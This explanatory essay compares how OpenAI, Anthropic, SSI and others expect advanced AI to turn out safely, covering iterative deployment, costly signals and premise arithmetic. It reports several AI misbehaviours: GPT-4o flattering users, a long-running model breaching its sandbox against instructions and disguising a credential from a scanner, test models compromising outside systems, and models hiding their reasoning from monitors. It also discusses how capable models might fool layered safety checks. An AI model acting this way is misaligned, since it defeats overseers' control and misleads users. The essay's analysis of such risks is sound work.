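# How rival AI companies expect advanced AI to turn out safely

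## What is a theory of victory, and how can one be read from what a company says and does?

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems come from a small group of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China. As of December 2026, the three leaders are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes Claude. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, the laboratory inside Google that makes Gemini. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them, as do several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. Nvidia, headed by Jensen Huang, sells the chips that much of the industry uses. People in the field call a developer at or near the front a frontier company or frontier lab.

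Several of the people who run these companies expect AI to do immense good but also think it could go catastrophically wrong. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis described an intense commercial and geopolitical race in which the technology was advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. The companies are still building it. That is reasonable only if their leaders have some idea of how AI could turn out well, and their ideas differ.

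The differences depend on a few concepts. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend, even when nobody is checking. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, though the term is vague, as Fortune (2025) noted. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A ten-year takeoff would leave time to pass laws and repair mistakes, but one of a few months might not.

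Takeoff speed depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. Part of this loop already exists. According to Fudan University's account of a company report, by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its internal repositories, up from less than 10% before early 2025. But writing code is only part of research, and people still made many of the decisions about what to try.

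A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weights model, and its developer cannot recall it. A company keeps a closed model on its own servers, where it can monitor how customers use the model and cut them off.

### A term from military strategy

Strategists use "theory of victory" for an account of what would count as winning a war and a broad plan for getting there. Winning is harder to define than it sounds. Bartholomees, a military historian at the US Army War College, gave the example of Saddam Hussein, whose forces lost badly in the first Gulf War but whose regime survived. Survival had become his objective once the coalition intervened, so from his own point of view he had won. Similarly, an AI company can succeed at one level, by releasing a model without incident or taking the largest share of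 the market, and still leave the world no closer to a safe outcome.

Some people in AI governance used the term "theory of victory" before 2024, when the research group Convergence Analysis built a framework around it. In that framework, a theory of victory combines an endgame with a strategy. The endgame is a state in which the risk of an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction is negligible and remains so, with an expected time to failure of hundreds or thousands of years. It must also leave humanity free to change course later. The strategy must be plausible and specify what somebody should do, so hoping that progress will hit a technical wall does not qualify. The group thinks the world has never met this demanding standard for nuclear weapons, because mutual deterrence works only while the nuclear powers behave rationally.

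Convergence Analysis worked through three candidates without choosing between them:

- Under a moratorium, states agree to prevent AI development beyond some threshold, indefinitely. If it held, it would work. It would also take tighter control over computing power, and more cooperation between rivals, than the world has ever managed.
- An "AI leviathan" is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that has the power to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. It would solve the problem of enforcement. But a mistake in its design might be permanent, and the whole idea presupposes that its builders have already solved alignment.
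- Defensive acceleration, a term from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, means speeding up protective technologies so that defence stays ahead of attack. Its weak points are that markets do not reliably reward such work and that nobody can always tell in advance which technologies will favour the defender.

All three are plans for governments or for the world as a whole. Convergence Analysis doubted that companies left to the profit motive would put defensive technologies first. A company's own theory of victory is therefore more modest. It describes what a safe outcome looks like and the chain of events that the company's leaders expect to lead there. A premise is a claim about the world that must be true for those events to lead to that outcome.

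### Five questions to put to a company

Few companies have written such an account down. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, reviewed the publications of eight developers. It found research agendas and safety policies at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but no explicit strategy for keeping human-level AI aligned or under control. Z.ai told the institute it was still working on one. None of the eight had published a numerical limit on the chance of failure it would accept.

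An outsider has to assemble the theory from pieces, and fixed questions help to keep the comparison fair. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, used four fixed dimensions to compare manifestos about AI risk, including the future that each camp wants and its diagnosis of present society. For companies, five questions cover the ground:

1. Which danger does the company fear most?
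2. What does it expect to produce safety?
3. What must the company itself do?
4. What must others do, whether rivals, governments or the public?
5. What happens if a premise turns out to be false?

Nearly every part of a theory of victory depends on which danger it is meant to prevent. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, distinguishes three: takeover by misaligned AI, war that grows out of competition over AI, and the use of AI by a small group to concentrate power. A remedy for one may do little for another, or make it worse. For example, a longer American lead over China looks less valuable to people who hope for safety through an international balance of power.

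Companies answer the question about false premises least often, but it matters because the best strategy depends on the facts. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three strategies. Cooperative development is best if there is plenty of time and alignment is fairly easy. Pursuing strategic advantage becomes more attractive if time is short and cooperation looks unlikely. A global moratorium may become necessary if alignment is very hard. So a company that has committed itself to one strategy is relying on assumptions about how hard alignment is and how much time remains, even if its leaders have never said how likely they think those assumptions are to be true.

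### Which evidence counts for most

Essays, interviews and open letters are the most plentiful evidence about a company's theory, but also the weakest, because nearly everyone who writes them has a commercial interest. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that companies that sell closed models stand to gain if governments scrutinise open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who warned of rules that entrench the largest firms. Defenders of open models have commercial interests too. Nvidia, which sells chips to whoever runs those models, published a letter with its allies in defence of open weights in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* observed that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model.

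A company would probably have made these statements whether or not its leaders believed them, so an outsider can learn little from them, even if they are true. This problem is familiar to scholars of international relations. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that people cannot credibly convey what they privately know when others can see that they have a motive to mislead. For example, in Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Amodei wrote that protecting American AI companies from competition had never been his goal, which readers cannot check from the text.

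Statements deserve more credit when they go against the speaker's interest and concede a point to a competitor. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei, in turn, called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Published policies are stronger evidence of a company's theory of victory than statements are. The most important are safety frameworks, in which a company sets out capability thresholds (defined levels of ability, such as being able to give real help with building a biological weapon) and the safeguards it will apply when a model reaches them. Staff, journalists and regulators can compare the company's conduct with the text. Such public promises are an example of what CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called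 a costly signal in a 2023 brief: a statement or action that would harm the sender's political standing, reputation or finances if it backed down.

How tightly a pledge binds a company depends on what the company loses by breaking it, and so far that loss looks small. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached certain danger points. The institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted. But even readers who distrust the grades can check a change in a published policy by comparing the old version with the new one.

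Costly actions are the strongest evidence of a company's theory of victory. CSET's list includes unrecoverable upfront spending, such as on testing facilities; later costs, such as continued verification; and investments that may eventually pay for themselves, such as more interpretable models. Giving up sales is also costly. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page technical report on Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but declined to release the model to the public because of its skill at cyberattacks. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could prepare first.

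Even an action like this is hard to interpret, because the announcement also advertised the model's power and outsiders cannot see how much revenue Anthropic gave up. The action is still better evidence of what the company fears than any essay about cyberattacks. A new data centre costs billions too, but it mainly shows that a company expects customers.

### What a chain of premises does to the odds

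Suppose a company's plan depends on five premises: the company stays at the frontier, its tests reveal dangerous behaviour, its researchers can fix what the tests reveal, rivals adopt the same fixes, and all this happens before the models grow too capable to correct. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, and the truth of one doesn't change the odds of the others, the chance that all five hold is only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, even though each one is likely. For the plan to have an 80% chance of success, each premise would have to be about 96% likely.

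Real premises are rarely independent. If alignment is easy, tests are more trustworthy, fixes work more often and rivals can copy them with little effort. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each premise has a 95% chance of being true if it is easy and 65% if it is hard. Each premise is still 80% likely overall, but the plan succeeds about 44% of the time: 77% if alignment is easy and 12% if it is hard. If the five premises were always all true or all false together, the figure would be 80%. Correlation can also lower the odds below the 33% that independent premises would give. A company that takes longer over its safeguards, for example, may lose its place at the frontier, making one premise true and another false. If we know only that each premise is 80% likely, the plan's chance of success could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

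Fallback plans raise the total chance of success. In the independent case, a second plan that works half the time when the first has failed raises it from 33% to 66%. This is the practical reason why Convergence Analysis wanted a theory of victory to be a set of conditionals, with a different strategy ready for each scenario. But a fallback has to work in the conditions that made the main plan fail. In the easy-or-hard example, four failures in five happen when alignment is hard. A fallback that works 80% of the time in the easy case and 20% in the hard one averages 50% across the two, yet it raises the total only from 44% to 62%. A fallback that works 50% of the time however hard alignment is would raise it to 72%. In either case, somebody has to notice the failure in time and be willing to switch.

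The 80% is invented, and this kind of arithmetic is easy to abuse. A hostile critic can split one premise into three, rate each part at 80%, and lower the premise's probability to 51% without learning anything. The multiplication is more useful for finding the premise that the others depend on than for producing a final number.

### The manifestos of July 2026

Many of these premises became public during two weeks of July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 had reached frontier-level performance. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* mapped the documents that followed by their position on whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it.

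- 14 July: Hassabis proposed a standards body, with industry money and federal oversight, to test frontier models before release.
- 24 July: Huang promoted the Nvidia letter, which presents open models as a means of defence.
- 27 July: Amodei, writing for Anthropic, called for mandatory safety tests and tighter limits on chips for China, and rejected a ban on open weights.
- 28 July: Zuckerberg (2026), in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, cast wide access to superintelligence as a safeguard against control by a few.
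- 28 July: Employees of frontier companies, 1,324 of them by Willison (2026)'s count, asked the US government to support tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI advances.

On this reading, Huang and Zuckerberg fear a small set of gatekeepers, while Amodei and the petitioners fear capabilities that spread or grow faster than anyone can contain. Altman shares parts of both positions. OpenAI sells closed models and backs investment in open ones, and he wants the government to hold the tools for pacing AI development.

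The camps agree on some policies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis broadly agree that outsiders should test frontier models before release. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg, too, wants governments and other institutions to coordinate over biological risks. Much of the remaining disagreement is factual and concerns whether attackers or defenders gain more when everyone has a dangerous capability. The signatories of the Nvidia letter expect defenders to gain more, because many more people can then find and repair weaknesses. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that attackers will. His example is biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence takes years to build.

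## Does releasing AI step by step give society time to adapt?

Defenders' ability to keep ahead of attackers depends partly on how much warning they get, and OpenAI's plan for a safe outcome is largely a way to provide that warning. OpenAI releases a model, and users run into its failures while those are still small. The company fixes the failures while schools, employers, courts and governments adjust to what the model can do. Then it releases a stronger model and repeats the process, which it calls iterative deployment. If this works, everyone will have prepared for superintelligence by practising on a long series of weaker systems.

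OpenAI is supposed to learn from the loop how its models go wrong, while everyone else learns what AI can do and how to live with it. A company can learn a lot about a model by letting some of its own staff use it, but the public can learn only from models it can use or at least see at work. So far, there is much stronger evidence that OpenAI learns from deployment than that society does.

### From GPT-2 to a continuous path

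OpenAI first tried releasing a model in stages with GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. In February 2019 the company published only a small version because it feared that people would misuse the full one. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that many academics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. No wave of misuse followed. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, who doubted in 2019 that the staged release had achieved much, since others could easily replicate the work. Huyen thought it might still set a useful precedent.

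Altman explained the reasoning behind this practice in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT launched, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The essay defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes are fairly low. Releasing weaker systems first was also meant to avoid a situation in which humanity has only one chance to get things right. Altman wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the harms of releasing models, such as helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits. He didn't specify how anyone would tell when that had happened.

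Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gave a stronger argument for the theory. The company now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If so, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and releasing a model becomes a form of safety work. OpenAI had previously pictured AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, the only way to prepare is to practise by treating today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2.

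In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that society "is resilient, creative, and adapts quickly". He argued that people are amazed by each new ability but soon take it for granted, so even an enormous transformation will feel manageable to those living through it.

### The argument from unused computing power

Companies that release models in steps still have to decide how quickly the steps should come. Altman's 2023 essay made a separate argument for starting early, in a passage that the forum post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* reproduces. Altman thought it would be safest if AGI arrived early and the takeoff after it was slow. He also thought an early start made a slow takeoff more likely, because it would leave less of a "compute overhang", meaning computing power that exists but that AI developers aren't yet using.

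In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander sets out an argument that pausing AI research could make later progress more sudden. If all research stopped for ten years while chipmakers carried on, powerful chips would be so plentiful when it resumed that developers could scale up the first human-level system almost at once. If developers push ahead now, they will already be using most of the available chips when they reach that level. Going further will mean building new data centres, which takes time and is hard to hide. Research done now also uses up the easy improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which a moderately superhuman AI could otherwise find and use to make itself far smarter without new hardware.

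The argument has several weaknesses. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that if AGI came very soon, developers would still be spending far less on computing than they could, leaving plenty of room for a sudden jump. Another replied that Altman probably meant a delay during which hardware kept improving. The exchange ended with a distinction between ten years of continuous research and ten years of stopping followed by a rapid restart. Only the restart clearly produces the overhang. The argument therefore works as an objection to a pause that leaves chip production alone, but much less well as an objection to slower research or a pause that also covers chips.

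Altman's investments are another problem. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argues that someone worried about an overhang shouldn't be trying to expand the world's supply of chips, and its author later added that OpenAI had secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025. A defender could reply that chips put straight into use are not an overhang. But the argument also relied on computing power being slow and difficult to expand, and spending on that scale weakens that assumption.

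Alexander doubted that the world should give up years of preparation now in exchange for a slower and better-managed final stretch. The world would certainly lose those years, and it would benefit only if companies and governments behaved well later, when the commercial temptation will be greatest. In his essay, Altman himself expected the last stages to go quickly even if the transition began slowly, which would leave people little time to adapt when they most needed it.

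### Four premises

For step-by-step release to lead to a safe outcome, four things have to be true:

1. Progress is continuous, so that each model is similar enough to the last for old lessons to apply.
2. Early failures resemble later ones, so that fixing a harmless failure is practice for a dangerous one.
3. No first failure is irreversible.
4. Institutions adapt faster than new models arrive.

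These premises tend to fail together, because a sudden jump in ability would make lessons from earlier systems less useful, make the first serious failure harder to reverse and leave institutions further behind.

### What two failures revealed

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users complained within days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In a post-mortem the following week, the company traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. The update had done well in standard tests and in small trials with users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off,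 but no test before launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It later promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

The loop worked quickly here. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, so it could restore the old version for everyone. But the failure was easy to catch, because users can see when they are being flattered. A model that misled its users skilfully would have drawn fewer complaints. A slight misalignment can also do a great deal of harm when multiplied by hundreds of millions of users, as Altman warned in his essay six weeks later.

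The second case never reached the public. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored access to a general-purpose model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models usually gave up when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. Once, its users told it to post some results only on the company's internal Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent about an hour finding a hole in the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, and then made the public submission. Another time, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem and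 disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would miss it. Controls that judged one action at a time were poor at catching this behaviour, because each step could look acceptable when the whole sequence was not.

OpenAI paused access to the model. Its staff built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows an entire task and can halt it. They also made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done. Then they replayed a small set of the situations in which it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill, but it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention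 of the safeguards in the several weeks before the report came out on 20 July.

This is good evidence for OpenAI's main conclusion, that using a model reveals things that testing misses. It is less encouraging about the second premise, because the tests OpenAI had built from experience with earlier models missed these failures. A model that works for days can go wrong in ways that a model that works for minutes can't, so a change in one ability, persistence, was enough to make the old tests inadequate.

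The GitHub submission also suggests that some failures can't be reversed. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already seen and used the method, and several later record-setting entries cited it. One of them came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which had found the idea during an evaluation by another company. The leaked method was a harmless way to train small language models faster, but if it had been dangerous, pausing the model would not have undone the leak.

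A more serious failure that summer happened before any deployment. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests for which staff had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. The models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, along with systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident as one of two reasons for greater caution. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to document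 the safety of any such frontier run before continuing it. The models in the incident affected the outside world while OpenAI was still testing them, whereas iterative deployment treats release as the point when those effects begin.

### Who has to prove what

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the decisions about GPT-2, objected to how the 2025 document described those decisions. Nolan reports that he said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each stage, which is what the company now calls iterative deployment. He said none of this had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

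Brundage worried mainly that if OpenAI remembers GPT-2 as a case of needless caution, the next person who wants to delay a model will look like an alarmist. That person will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company will keep releasing models. Brundage called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". GPT-2 proved harmless, but that doesn't show that the caution was a mistake, because a precaution can be sensible even if the harm never happens.

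OpenAI's document does partly address Brundage's criticism. In it, OpenAI argues that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised, and warns against assuming that current training methods will produce aligned models by default. The GPT-4o update, released less than two months after Brundage's criticism, is a better guide to what OpenAI does in practice. Some expert testers had misgivings, but OpenAI went ahead because the numbers looked fine. The stakes were fairly low, but the decision fit the pattern Brundage had described.

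Other critics doubted that the steps were small enough. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and differ only slightly, but that some of OpenAI's systems might differ a lot from their predecessors. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that gradual rollouts could expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone had fully dealt with them.

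Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, developed the point about step size in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He accepts that AGI will probably not appear overnight, but he thinks progress has already included several abrupt changes, such as GPT-4 and the first models trained to reason at length, and he expects more. He worries about changes that make existing safety methods stop working. Failure is likely to become much more dangerous at the same time, because greater capability causes both. A long record of small, fixable failures would then be falsely reassuring.

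Mowshowitz raises the same problem about OpenAI's "defence in depth", in which several layers of protection would all have to fail before anything went badly wrong. If five independent layers each stop 90% of failures, only one failure in 100,000 gets through. But a model clever enough to fool its safety tests may also be clever enough to fool the monitors and the investigators. In the extreme case, any failure that gets past the first layer gets past all the others too, so one in ten gets through. Mowshowitz suggests counting all the later layers as one second chance at most.

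He also thinks OpenAI considers only the direct effects of a release. ChatGPT gave the public experience with AI, but it also set off a rush of investment and turned OpenAI into a product company. A release can therefore help people adapt while leaving them less time to do it.

Even so, Mowshowitz thought iterative deployment had been right for GPT-2, and he still supported it in 2025, provided that a company used it partly to work out when to stop. OpenAI can point to some evidence that it does so. In the 2025 document, OpenAI anticipates models whose risks outweigh their benefits, and says it might limit access to trusted users, or release products that the AI has developed while keeping the AI itself private. When OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted Altman as saying that the company had always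 promised to act if capabilities outran safety.

OpenAI's best defence of gradual release is still the long-running model. Using it revealed failures that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, and critics who would rather test a system thoroughly before anyone uses it have to explain how they would have found them. But OpenAI found these failures with a small group of users it was watching closely. The case for trying models out in actual use is strong, but it doesn't show that hundreds of millions of people need to take part.

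### Can institutions keep up?

That leaves adaptation as the main safety argument for wide release, and it is the premise with the least evidence. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) observed that daily life went on when computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, by conversing like people. The same document says that most of the world still thinks of AI as chatbots and better search, although the systems have moved well beyond that. People haven't adapted to advances they haven't noticed, so the lack of disruption might not mean that society absorbs change easily.

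In 2023, Alexander described a policy designed for adaptation, in which a company would release a model, wait until society had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Releases have not slowed since. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, date the public launch of GPT-5.6 to 9 July 2026. Less than eight weeks later, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

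The interval between releases matters. If an institution needs eighteen months to adjust to a model and a stronger one arrives every six months, it will always be about three models behind. That may be tolerable if the models differ little, but if each is much more capable than the last, the institution will be writing rules for a technology that people have stopped using. Many institutions need more than eighteen months. A law can take years to pass, and a school curriculum can take longer to change.

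OpenAI no longer writes as though society will adapt on its own, at least in cybersecurity. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. The company wants governments to require better security, pay for it and give defenders advanced AI before attackers have the same tools. This is a more plausible account of resilience than a general faith in human flexibility, because OpenAI says who has to do what and acknowledges a deadline. However, the outcome then depends on governments that OpenAI doesn't control.

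### Models that the public has not seen

Society can adapt only to systems it knows about. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, is based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, because the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. According to the sources, the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it to the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff have also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

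The sources are anonymous and Mills doesn't measure the gap, but other evidence supports their account. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using a model it had no plans to release, called "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the improvement was noticeable but smaller than the jump to Mythos earlier in the year, and that the company described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions. By November, a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

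Some of the delay comes from government requests. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess it. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Altman told staff that this was not OpenAI's preferred long-term approach. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April, Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* noted that no major language model since GPT-2 had faced a similar delay over fears of social disruption. It suggested that companies might start routinely keeping their best models for themselves.

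Withholding models is a serious problem for OpenAI's theory because it can create the sudden jump that gradual release was meant to prevent. Even if each model the company builds is only a little better than the last, the public will see long pauses and large leaps if the company releases only every fourth one. If the company never releases its best models, the public will keep adapting to systems well behind its most capable ones.

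Withholding a model doesn't remove the danger either. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of the model. Unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face break-in. The company still takes on the risk when it withholds a model, but outsiders get little of the experience that was supposed to prepare them.

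A company can narrow the gap without a general release by giving defenders early access, publishing detailed accounts of what its internal models do, or selling products built on a strong model without offering the model itself. The July 2026 report on the long-running model, for example, let outsiders learn about a kind of failure from a system they couldn't use. But they learned of it only after OpenAI had repaired the safeguards and restored access, and only because the company chose to tell them.

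### The plan to release nothing

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) took the opposite approach and planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, its single goal and only product. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, left in May 2024 and founded SSI a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 recounts in *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) that SSI called its approach "scale in peace". With no products to update or rankings to climb, it could develop capability and safety together. Investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025, although it had no products or revenue.

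This plan needs none of the four premises. SSI wouldn't have to learn from public failures or wait for institutions to catch up. But the plan assumes that researchers can make a superintelligence safe before anyone outside the company has used a weaker version, which is a very demanding premise. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this difficulty with Sutskever in November 2025. He said that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and that he could think of no engineering field that had made its products safer through thinking alone.

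Sutskever had already moved some way from the original plan. When Patel asked whether SSI would still go straight to superintelligence, he said "maybe". His argument for doing so was that a company in the market has to join a rat race that forces difficult trade-offs. His arguments against were that superintelligence might take a long time and that it is valuable for people to see powerful AI out in the world. He said that reading an essay about what AI will do doesn't compare with watching an AI do it. Even the direct route would end in a gradual release, since he imagined the first superintelligence as an eager and very fast learner that would pick up jobs by doing them.

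Later in the interview, Sutskever went further and said that he now placed more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance". He argued that future AI is so hard to imagine, even for people who work on it, that they need to be shown it. He expected that as AI became visibly powerful, rival companies would start to cooperate on safety, and governments and the public would want to act. OpenAI makes the same argument about adaptation, but Sutskever's company was founded on avoiding the market. The argument therefore counts for more from him than from Altman, who has products to sell, although Sutskever, who put superintelligence 5 to 20 years away, would also need revenue eventually if it took a long time to arrive.

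In late August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that SSI, which had by then raised $7 billion, might be about to present its first product. 机器之心 traced the rumours to investors, one of whom had said on a podcast that SSI planned to release a model that month. SSI had published no research in the previous two years. If its technical approach is as different as Sutskever told Patel it was, even a modest first model will be a kind of system that outsiders have had no chance to study.

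## Can one careful company raise the standards of its rivals?

While Sutskever kept Safe Superintelligence out of the market, Anthropic entered it hoping to change what companies compete over. Its leaders assume that others will build very powerful AI whether or not Anthropic takes part. They conclude that the world is safer with a careful company at the front, where it can study the strongest models, show that caution is good for business, and give its rivals reasons to copy it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which safer practice wins a company staff, customers or reputation, so its rivals adopt it too.

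### The case for building at the frontier

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, traces the theory to his early years in the field, when some people thought of AI as carrying a fixed chance of disaster. He thought the chance depended on how carefully developers trained a model, how well they could see inside it, and whether they would hold it back if something looked wrong. A company that made these choices well, and influenced others to do the same, could leave the world at less risk than if the company had never existed.

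Anthropic could be the most careful developer in the world and still fail to meet that standard if its models and its competition with OpenAI added more danger than its example removed.

Part of the case is that safety researchers need frontier models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to judge its own answers against written principles. Researchers need to know how well such methods work as models grow. They would also need a large model to prove that large models are very dangerous, if they turn out to be.

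OpenAI's long-running model supports this argument, since its worst behaviour came from a persistence that earlier models lacked. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If researchers could learn so little about dangerous models from those of 2023, Anthropic gained less from building them than it suggested when it first made the argument. The argument is much stronger now, but it only requires access to models about as good as the best, which a company can have without leading.

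The rest of the case is that a careful company can influence its rivals. In a June 2023 submission to a US government agency, Anthropic (2023) listed setting corporate norms and voluntary standards as part of its mission, alongside safety research and policy work. In his November essay, Amodei explains how these norms are supposed to spread. He says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, X. Amodei asks candidates who accept an offer to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

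This mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, but the evidence for it is thin. Amodei doesn't name a practice or a company, and he is describing his own success. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but notes that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise X, so rivals may overestimate how much X matters to recruits.

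Amodei also admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field, even though it lets a company do more to raise its rivals' standards. In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading.

### When a practice spreads without a law

A company can gain talent, sales and trust from being seen to follow a practice. Without a law requiring the practice, it spreads to rivals only if that benefit is greater than the yearly cost of following it.

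Publishing a safety framework easily passes this test. Suppose a framework costs a company $3 million a year in staff time and helps it hire ten researchers, each worth $1 million a year more than the next-best candidate. Then b is $10 million a year, so even a cynical rival should publish one.

Suppose a company spends $200 million a year on computing power to search its unreleased models for hidden misbehaviour. If customers and recruits could confirm that the search was thorough, their trust might be worth $300 million to the company. But they can't confirm it, and a company that skimped could make the same claim, so their trust is worth only 5% of that. Then b is $15 million, and the practice doesn't spread, although it might do far more for safety than the framework.

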